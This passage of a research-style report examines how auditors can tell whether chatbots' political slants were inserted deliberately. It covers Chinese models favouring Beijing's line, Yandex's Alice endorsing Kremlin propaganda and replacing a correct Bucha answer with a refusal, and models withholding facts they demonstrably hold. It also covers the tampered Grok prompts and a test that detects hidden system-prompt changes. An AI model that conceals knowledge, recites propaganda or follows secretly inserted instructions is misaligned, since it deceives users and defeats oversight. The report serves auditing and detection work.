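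Companies under the same law can also produce very different models, as the contrast between GLM-5.3 Flash on human rights and Qwen3 Max on Taiwan shows. A duty to restrict content makes deliberate insertion more likely, but it leaves companies considerable choice over what their models say.

### When the question isn't about China

In April 2026, CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, tested whether Chinese models' answers about other countries also reflect Beijing's positions. It asked four of them the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections and human rights.

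Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far content about China displaced the country in question, with 2 or 3 counted as significant. When asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon turned to peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". Topics such as human rights or political opposition triggered these answers, and whether the country was friendly to China made little difference.

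The table shows how often each model gave such answers on the ten most affected topics, leaving out questions about Taiwan itself.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Across all 40 topics, only 551 of the 5,760 English answers, or about 10%, reached this level. Even so, the effect of language on three of the models is much larger than Pan and Xu's results suggest. Pan and Xu counted refusals, while CEIAS counted unwanted content about China. A model may decline about equally often in both languages but bring up Beijing's positions far more often in Mandarin.

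CEIAS can't show whether the developer's country matters more than the language, because it tested no models from outside China. An American model would probably not answer a question about Australia by praising the Chinese Communist Party, but only a test could confirm that. CEIAS also relied on automatic translation and a single LLM judge, and asked each question once per language. It used OpenRouter, whose hosts may add their own instructions.

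CEIAS thinks China's rules probably caused these answers. That is plausible, but a regulator or a company would have no obvious reason to want Kimi to ignore a question about Australia. Developers may have trained the models to give approved answers on sensitive topics, and that training may have unintentionally affected answers on other topics, including Australia. Pan and Xu describe a similar case in which DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao.

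The answers about Taiwan look more targeted. Qwen 3.5 rarely brought up China in other answers, but 97.5% of its answers about Taiwan showed significant Party influence. It stated that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China" even when asked about Taiwan's national cuisine. GLM-5 had the lowest share of such answers about Taiwan, at 50%.

### Yandex's Alice

Russia provides a comparison under a different legal system. In January 2026, Policy Genome published an audit of six chatbots, including Alice, from the Russian technology company Yandex. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Policy Genome's founder, Samokhodskyi (2026), describes asking seven questions about Russia's war in Ukraine in English, Ukrainian and Russian. One was whether Ukraine had staged the massacre in Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians in 2022. According to Res Publica, two evaluators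 scored the 126 responses, which works out at one per chatbot for each question in each language.

Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers (86%). In English, it refused six of the seven questions. In Ukrainian, it mostly refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Russia's war in Ukraine*). ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok never endorsed the propaganda in any language, though 5% to 19% of their answers presented established facts as a matter of perspective. The Russian language alone therefore doesn't explain Alice's answers.

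Alice's switch between refusing and answering is probably not due to chance, even with only seven questions. It refused six questions in English that it answered in Russian, and none the other way round. If language made no difference, all six changes would go the same way only about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). The evidence about DeepSeek is much weaker. Samokhodskyi reports that it used Kremlin terminology in 29% of its Russian answers, which is only two answers.

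In *I tested Russia's AI. It knows the truth*, Samokhodskyi describes asking Yandex's chatbot Alice in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice began with a correct answer, then replaced it with a refusal. He treats his recording of this as proof that Yandex had programmed Alice to hide the truth, but on the project's methods page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, he writes that the aim is "not to prove intent or infer causality".

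The recording is good evidence of a filter, and it shows that Alice could produce the correct answer in English. It doesn't explain the propaganda in Russian, which could come from post-training, search results or Russian state media in the training text. The Western models were also trained on Russian text, but Yandex may well have used much more of it.

Russian companies also have reasons to be cautious even without a specific order. In March 2022, Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces. A court later sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for talking about Bucha in a livestream.

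But officials may not want chatbots to avoid the subject altogether. *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (The Moscow Times, May 2024) reported that the head of the presidential human rights council had complained that Alice refused to discuss Bucha and the status of occupied eastern Ukraine. By the time of Samokhodskyi's audit, Alice answered all seven questions in Russian, mostly with the Kremlin's version. The change could have come from political pressure or from an ordinary update to the model.

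## What would show that a slant was put in deliberately?

Samokhodskyi's recording shows Alice's correct answer about Bucha being replaced. Showing that anyone at Yandex wanted that result would require different evidence.

### From "the answers differ" to "a state required it"

An auditor might make any of six claims about a slanted chatbot. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
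|---|---|---|
| The answers differ | Repeated questions in several wordings, under the same settings | Whether answers on neutral subjects differ as much |
| The difference is specific to a topic | Control questions and reference models | Whether the model lacks the fact |
| The model holds the fact it withholds | The same model giving the fact under other conditions, more often than guessing would | Which part of the system withholds it |
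| A particular component causes this | A comparison in which only that component changes | Whether anyone meant it to |
| The developer intended it | Instructions, training examples, word lists, internal messages or an admission | Why the developer wanted it |
| A state required it | A rule or order that covered this service at the time, and signs that the developer acted on it | How much choice the developer still had |

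An auditor doesn't have to establish these claims in order. A developer could train a model to deny the Xinjiang camps in every language, and then its answers wouldn't differ between languages. An audit may find little when the English answers are slanted too, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's small language gap shows. A lawyer can establish the claim at the other end of the table, that there is a legal duty, without asking a chatbot anything. Ko, for example, traces the duty to filter content to China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law and a set of 2020 rules on online content.

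A slant that a company inserts for fear of a fine is as deliberate as one it inserts out of conviction. Intent is easiest to show for service filters, because somebody has to decide what they block, but even a filter can block things that nobody meant it to. For example, Qwen's filter removed a reply that only named Xi Jinping as China's leader, and it's hard to believe that Alibaba meant to hide that fact.

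### How much should a finding change the auditor's mind?

Few findings settle whether someone put a slant in deliberately, but many make it more or less likely. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is. It is the probability of the finding if someone put the slant in deliberately, divided by its probability if no one did. A finding with a ratio of 1 isn't evidence either way.

The auditor multiplies the ratio by the odds they gave to insertion before seeing the finding. Suppose a language gap appears in 60% of models with an inserted slant and 40% of models without one. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If the auditor started with even odds (1 to 1, or 50%), finding a gap raises them to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%.

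The table repeats this calculation for two other findings. All the probabilities are invented. The last column shows the result if the auditor initially thinks insertion is only 10% likely.

| Finding | Probability if inserted | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | From 50% to | From 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language gap and nothing more | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| Refusal, on one topic only, of facts the model gives elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 91% | 53% |
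| No language gap | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 40% | 7% |

The topic-specific refusal is strong evidence of an inserted slant because half of the models with one show it, compared with 5% of models without one. Poor Chinese or a missing fact would affect other topics too, or produce a vague answer. The chance that the developer is innocent also depends on how likely insertion seemed before the test, so it isn't simply 5%. It is 9% if insertion seemed as likely as not, and 47% if insertion seemed only 10% likely.

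If an audit finds matching answers across languages, the probability that a slant was put in deliberately falls only from 50% to 40%, because a developer who inserts a slant may do so in every language.

An auditor can test reference models to estimate how often a finding occurs when no one inserted a slant. For favourable answers about China's government, 0.4 is probably far too low an estimate of that rate, since all seven non-Chinese models in *Model Audit* showed the gap. If none of their developers inserted it, the likelihood ratio can't be much above 1, though the size of the gap might still be informative.

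The other probability is harder to estimate, because nobody has a large collection of commercial models whose slant is known to be deliberate.

Several weak findings can't always be combined into a strong one. Their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the findings are independent once we know whether the slant was put in deliberately. If five audits each found a language gap with a ratio of 1.5 and met this condition, the combined ratio would be 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, which would raise the probability of deliberate slant from 50% to 88%. But if censored web text caused the gap in the first audit, it would cause it in the other four as well, so those four would add almost no evidence.

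### Does the model hold the fact it withholds?

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether Chinese models hold facts that they deny. They started with 960 questions on 12 topics, including Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and kept the 100 that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They tuned their methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90. For each test question, they compiled a list of facts from 20 answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and had a Google model check the facts. This produced more than 1,500 facts in all.

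The models sometimes gave the facts without special help. For example, when asked about the Uyghurs, Qwen3-32B usually generated falsehoods but occasionally answered truthfully. One accurate answer could be luck, so the researchers looked for ways to make truthful answers more common and counted how many of the listed facts appeared in the responses.

The largest change was in a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Across ten answers to each question, it originally gave 26% of the facts. After further training on examples of honesty unrelated to the sensitive topics, it gave 73%. That training couldn't have supplied the missing facts, so the model must have contained most of them already, though a few may have been guesses, such as that people remember the Tiananmen dead with candles. Prompting methods also produced many more facts from three much larger models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528.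 No method removed every false statement.

The models could also identify many of their own falsehoods. The researchers showed each model one of its earlier answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether it was false. The Qwen models did this nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini, though leaving out answers on which the scoring measures disagreed had made the task easier. But when the researchers instead asked the smaller model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

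These results rule out ignorance as the explanation for most of the missing facts. They also don't depend on a difference between languages. The paper's sample questions are all in English, so an auditor could find this kind of withheld knowledge even in a model that gives the same false answer in English and Chinese.

Casademunt and colleagues describe the models as "trained to censor", but withheld knowledge alone doesn't show that they were. A model that has learned from both Chinese state media and foreign newspapers has two accounts of Xinjiang, and it may usually produce the official one because the wording of the question makes that account more likely. Waight and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on scripted news. Even when that copy described China as a democratic country, it probably retained much of what it had learned in English about Chinese politics. A test like this one might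 have found withheld knowledge there too, although nobody had trained the copy to deny or refuse anything.

Flat refusals are harder to explain this way. When a model refuses to state a fact it has demonstrably learned, the refusal probably comes from post-training, though it may only be part of a more general caution.

### Looking inside the model

When a model's weights are public, researchers can examine its internal state as well as its answers. A model converts each question into long lists of numbers, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the type of question from those numbers. If a probe can identify politically sensitive questions, that does not by itself show that the developer built in a detector for them.

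*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* shows why this doesn't follow. Its probes separated 24 sensitive questions from 24 control questions with 100% accuracy in all nine models. They also perfectly separated questions about food from questions about technology. They even reached 100% with shuffled labels, when "sensitive" and "control" meant nothing. In one model, each list contained 4,096 numbers, enough for a classifier to find a rule that fits any division of 48 questions.

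A better test trains the probe on five sensitive topics and checks it on a sixth that it hasn't seen. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. With the real labels, it was between 93.8% and 100% in the best layer of each of eight models. These models seem to have a general concept of political sensitivity in China, but a model can learn that Tiananmen and Tibet have something in common just from its training text. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99%, higher than the DeepSeek model, and no one suspects Microsoft of deliberately training it to detect topics that are sensitive for the Communist Party.

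A model can also have this concept without acting on it. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, refused none of the sensitive questions in English and about 6% in Chinese, although probes could identify those questions. The paper treats Yi as a case of detection without censorship, but it bases this on refusals and reports no score for how closely Yi's answers followed the official line. The paper's own results for Qwen show that judging censorship by refusals alone can be misleading.

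To find out whether the concept affects the answers, the next experiment suppressed the corresponding internal signal in four models. The refusals disappeared in all four, but three of the models had refused very few questions before. DeepSeek's small model had refused two of 48, Phi three and GLM-4 five. Suppressing an unrelated signal changed Phi's count by four, more than its original three refusals. The evidence is much better for Qwen3-8B, which had refused 17 of 72 questions before the suppression and none after it, while unrelated signals changed the count by no more than two.

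The paper's further conclusion, that models other than Qwen3-8B answered accurately once the signal was gone, overstates the change. Human raters classed 15 of 32 answers as accurate before the intervention and 17 after it, and evasive answers fell from six to four.

Qwen3-8B instead described the wrong event in 39% of its answers, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen. According to the paper, this model stores the facts and the restriction so close together that removing the restriction damages the facts. Another 19% of the answers were incoherent. Suppressing a signal for ordinary safety refusals left a similar share incoherent but produced no wrong events, which is evidence against general damage from the intervention as the cause of these errors.

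*Detection Is Cheap* ranks evidence of this kind in four levels. These are a probe that separates the questions, a probe that also works on new topics, an intervention that changes the model's behaviour, and errors after the intervention that show what the signal contained. All four levels concern how a finished model works. The paper attributes the restriction to post-training, but it does not compare the models before and after that stage.

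### When the answer leaves out what the reasoning mentions

An outsider can compare the visible reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 with its final answer without access to the weights. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* did this in early 2025 with 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed, all but two of them written in Chinese. R1 returned an error or an empty response for 12 topics. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning contained keywords from the question but the final answer contained none.

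The keywords came from the question itself. Reasoning usually begins by restating the question, so they would appear there even if the model had no information about the topic. The result shows that R1's answers changed the subject, but not that the model worked out facts in its reasoning and then hid them.

The same thing never happened with 20 harmless topics, such as global warming and the Suez Canal blockage. But with so few topics, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing no cases even if the rate on harmless topics were also 11%. None of the harmless topics concerned China's own affairs, so they can't show how R1 handles everyday Chinese news.

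In a second test, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's answer as what R1 should have written. Words such as "transparency", "fact" and "objective" often appeared in V3's answers but not in R1's. So did "dimension" and "core", which suggests that some of the difference was just V3's style. V3 also has restrictions, so the comparison can't detect anything that both models leave out. Historical topics may be an example. About a quarter of them triggered censorship, yet the two models' answers were always fairly similar. The paper suggests that both the reasoning and the answer may have drifted away from the question.

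To show that a chatbot withheld knowledge, an auditor would need to find a specific fact in its reasoning, such as the army's killing of protesters, that is missing from its answer. Even that wouldn't identify the cause, which the paper acknowledges could be training data, later tuning or a filter. The visible reasoning is also generated text and may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

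### Before and after post-training

Some developers publish a model's weights from both before and after post-training. If the slant appears only in the later version, post-training is the likely cause.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) automate this kind of comparison. They train a clean model to match the suspect model's internal numbers on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and look for subjects on which the numbers still differ. The auditor doesn't need to know in advance what to look for, because the numbers should differ most on the subject of the hidden behaviour.

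With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the group of prompts about sensitive Chinese politics stood out, at four to five standard deviations above harmless prompts. Comparing Meta's Llama 2 before and after its post-training showed no such difference. This suggests that something in Qwen's post-training specifically changed how it handles Chinese politics, though a single American model is a weak control.

The result for an early DeepSeek model was much weaker. The same group stood out by 0.9 or 1.8 standard deviations, depending on the measure, and no relevant group was among the ten highest of the 518. Haselhorst and colleagues call the signal for both Chinese models "detectable but modest", but for DeepSeek it is hard to distinguish from chance.

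Comparing related models can also help show where a slant comes from. Ko, citing the research in *R1dacted*, notes that R1's censorship carried over to models that had learned from its answers, which suggests that it came from training rather than from software around the API. Casademunt and colleagues found that the transfer can be incomplete. A version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output gave false answers much less often than R1 itself. They suggest that this may be because the original Llama was not censored.

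### Why finding the cause doesn't reveal the aim

Haselhorst and colleagues say that comparing a model before and after post-training can't establish intent. The weights contain the effects of post-training but no record of why anyone chose the training examples.

Suppose a test proved that post-training had made a model refuse questions about Tiananmen. Engineers might have written those refusals to satisfy a regulator. They might also have bought a general safety dataset without noticing that it included such refusals. Or raters might have marked down anything political because they were nervous about approving it. The model could behave the same way in all three cases, but the developer set out to restrict the topic only in the first.

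Developers can also copy a slant by training on another model's answers. When Casademunt and colleagues trained a Qwen model on DeepSeek's answers to ordinary chat questions, it became less truthful about the sensitive topics. They measured this on only ten questions, so the evidence is weak. If the result holds, a company could make its model more evasive about Tiananmen without any training examples that mention China.

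Comparing a model before and after post-training can also miss a deliberate slant. If a company removed foreign reporting on Xinjiang from the pretraining text, the model would already be slanted before post-training, and both versions might give the same poor answers. A test for withheld knowledge might also find nothing, because the model would never have learned the facts.

To tell these histories apart, an investigator needs evidence about the people involved. The training examples would help a great deal, especially if they paired sensitive questions with approved answers. The instructions to the raters, the filter's word list, staff messages discussing them, or testimony from someone who was there would also help. An outside auditor usually has none of these, although regulators and courts can sometimes demand them.

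### What settled the Grok case

In May 2025, xAI said that someone had tampered with Grok, so nobody had to infer this from the chatbot's answers. According to IT-Online, the company said the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". This is direct evidence of the instruction's aim.

Kröger and Barkett (2025) point out in *Don't Change My View* that xAI never published the altered prompt. The company also didn't identify the person responsible or explain the motive. Its admission that somebody changed the prompt is credible, because a company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing event. But outsiders can't check its claim that the change was unauthorised, which is more convenient for the company. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

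The February instruction is better documented. It told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found it in the reasoning Grok displayed, and an xAI executive confirmed that an employee had added it. Its wording was stronger evidence of its purpose than slanted answers alone would have been.

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone can see each revision. Engadget reported that the company also promised extra checks on staff who edit the prompt and a team to monitor answers around the clock. When Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler in July 2025, readers could see from the published prompts that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and that the company then deleted the line. But xAI later blamed a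 separate update that had exposed the bot to older instructions, so a published prompt may not include everything the operator tells the model.

### Would a consistency check have caught it?

Comparing languages would probably not have revealed the May change. A system prompt normally applies regardless of the language the user writes in, so Grok's answers in English and German might both have brought up South Africa.

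Comparing access channels had a better chance. According to xAI's post in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), the change affected the prompt for the bot that replies to users on the social network X. Grok's website and API may have had different prompts. If the website and API answered normally while the bot didn't, the auditor could have traced the problem to the software around the bot.

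The auditor would also have had to ask at the right time and about the right subjects. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the false claims appeared for several hours in answers to unrelated questions. Answers to questions about South Africa might not have raised much suspicion, since a chatbot can reasonably discuss a claim when asked about it. The control questions would have been far more revealing. If a model brings up violence against white South Africans in reply to an unrelated question, and wasn't doing so the day before, it has almost certainly changed recently. Censored training text or a lack of facts wouldn't explain the change, though a technical fault might.

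An auditor can compare a chatbot's answers with its own earlier ones, using a statistical test that Kröger and Barkett adapted for this purpose. The auditor asks a fixed set of questions several times, waits, and asks them again. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and measures how similar the two batches are on average. It then repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the batches and measures the similarity again. If the real batches are less similar than almost all of the shuffled ones, the chatbot's answers have probably changed.

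The researchers tested this by altering system prompts themselves. Some altered prompts gave the model a religious outlook, while others made it believe a political conspiracy theory and told it to hide that belief. The test correctly sorted 95% to 100% of the altered and unaltered pairs, depending on the model and the type of prompt. For a more realistic trial, the researchers added a conservative Christian outlook to Grok 4's long published prompt. The test detected all 37 altered cases and raised no false alarms in the 13 unaltered ones. Those 37 cases all used the same altered prompt, so they show that the test can reliably detect one change, but not how it would perform on subtler ones.

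The test also detects changes that don't matter. Spelling mistakes in a system prompt can trigger it, and a routine model update probably would too. At the 5% threshold that Kröger and Barkett used, a daily check would produce about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but make small changes harder to detect. A daily check could also easily have missed a change that lasted only a few hours.

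A comparison over time also needs answers from before the slant appeared. It could have detected the edit to Grok because the bot had behaved differently the day before, but it would show no change in a model that had denied the Xinjiang camps since its release.
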